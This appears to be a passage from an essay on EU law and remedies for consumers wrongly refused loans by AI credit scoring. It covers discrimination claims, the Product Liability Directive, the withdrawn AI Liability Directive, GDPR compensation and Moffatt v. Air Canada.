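Some failures may be discriminatory, such as when a system marks people down for taking parental leave. EU law prohibits discrimination in access to goods and services on grounds of sex and of race or ethnic origin, and many national laws cover more grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an adequate justification. A rule that penalises gaps in employment could indirectly discriminate against women.

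The customer must first present facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The bank must then prove that it did not discriminate. This shift in the burden of proof gives customers limited help, because one customer cannot see how the bank treats everyone else. An audit report showing that a parental leave gap turned 30 of 200 test approvals into refusals would give a customer strong initial evidence, but a refusal letter alone might give them none.

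A Finnish case shows that such claims can succeed. In 2018 the country's non-discrimination tribunal considered a case in which the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit online. The company had used statistics about characteristics including gender, first language, age and place of residence, without examining the applicant's own income or finances. The tribunal found that he would probably have received credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice and threatened a €100,000 fine if the company continued. Svea Ekonomi's scoring rules were simple enough for the tribunal to compare applicants directly, which would be much harder with a model that combines hundreds of variables.

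### The new Product Liability Directive

An explanation may not make up for what the refusal cost the customer. Suppose the customer had paid a €5,000 deposit for building work and lost it when the bank refused the loan. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, looks promising at first because it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

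Under the directive, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in two ways:

- **Disclosure:** if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
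- **Presumptions:** the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules relevant to the harm, or if it obviously malfunctions. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

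A patient injured by a faulty AI-controlled radiation machine could benefit greatly, since few patients could reconstruct the software's behaviour on their own. The refused customer could not, because the lost deposit is a purely financial loss and the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The legislators also specified that discrimination and breaches of privacy should not by themselves trigger liability under the directive.

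If a customer became clinically depressed after the refusal, the directive would cover that kind of harm. The claim would still be difficult, because the directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a credit score is not unsafe in the ordinary sense. The customer could also sue under national contract or negligence law, but the directive's rules that make a claim easier to prove would not apply.

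### The law the EU withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with some of those other claims, namely those based on fault outside a contract. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

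Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the EU had just adopted the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, and should see how they worked before adding a third law. They also argued that national courts had long experience with negligence and that businesses already faced enough new rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Critics warned that it would leave companies with 27 national systems and victims without access to the evidence they needed.

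The critics are right that the Product Liability Directive does not fill the gap, since it excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. Waiting for experience also has a drawback, because people who cannot get evidence rarely sue, and the missing lawsuits may be mistaken for a lack of harm.

But the proposal would probably have done little for the refused customer. Each country would still have decided which losses to compensate, and some, including Germany, restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The proposal's recitals also excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI system had only provided information or advice, so the bank could have pointed to the officer who confirmed the refusal. A better replacement would give claimants access to evidence whenever a company relies substantially on an AI output, the test the Court of Justice applied to Article 22 in the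 SCHUFA case.

### What ordinary law already does

The customer could seek compensation more directly under the GDPR. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial or emotional damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and the Court of Justice has ruled that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. If the wrong employment history broke the accuracy principle, the customer could claim the €5,000, but would have to prove that the bank would have approved the loan with the correct data and that the refusal cost them the deposit. The score of 641 would be strong evidence that the bank would have approved the loan, though the bank might argue that it could have refused for another reason.

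Older law can also deal with companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a Canadian customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that travellers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The customer relied on this, kept a screenshot and later asked for the discount. Air Canada refused because the correct policy was on another page of its website.

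Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and that the customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

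The tribunal decided the case without any AI law and rejected the excuse that the computer did it. But a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a written statement, had relied on it and could calculate the loss from two fares. The refused customer would have a similar case if the bank's chatbot had promised that parental leave would not affect the application. A credit score comes with no such promise, so the customer would have to look for the mistake inside the bank.

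### What remains of the HLEG's promise

The HLEG wanted people to be able to identify the organisation accountable for a decision, understand how it was made, contest it and obtain redress. In consumer lending, the law now provides for the first three. The GDPR makes the bank answerable as controller, and the customer can obtain an explanation and a review under consumer credit law or, for automated decisions, the GDPR. The customer can obtain compensation only by proving that the bank broke a law and that the breach caused a loss.

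The group had suggested an explanation and an apology after discrimination. The explanation is now often a right, but there is no general right to an apology. There is also no general duty to find and inform past customers whom a faulty system wrongly refused. If the firm discovers the parental leave problem in 2028, people refused in 2027 may have good claims and never learn of them.

ALTAI's promise to correct wrong decisions made by "a perfectly functioning system" has the weakest legal support. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a self-employed translator who has an irregular income but has never missed a payment. The bank uses accurate data, discriminates against nobody and explains that irregular income lowered the score. The translator can ask for a review, but if the reviewer applies the same lending policy and refuses again, none of these laws entitles the translator to the loan or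 to compensation.
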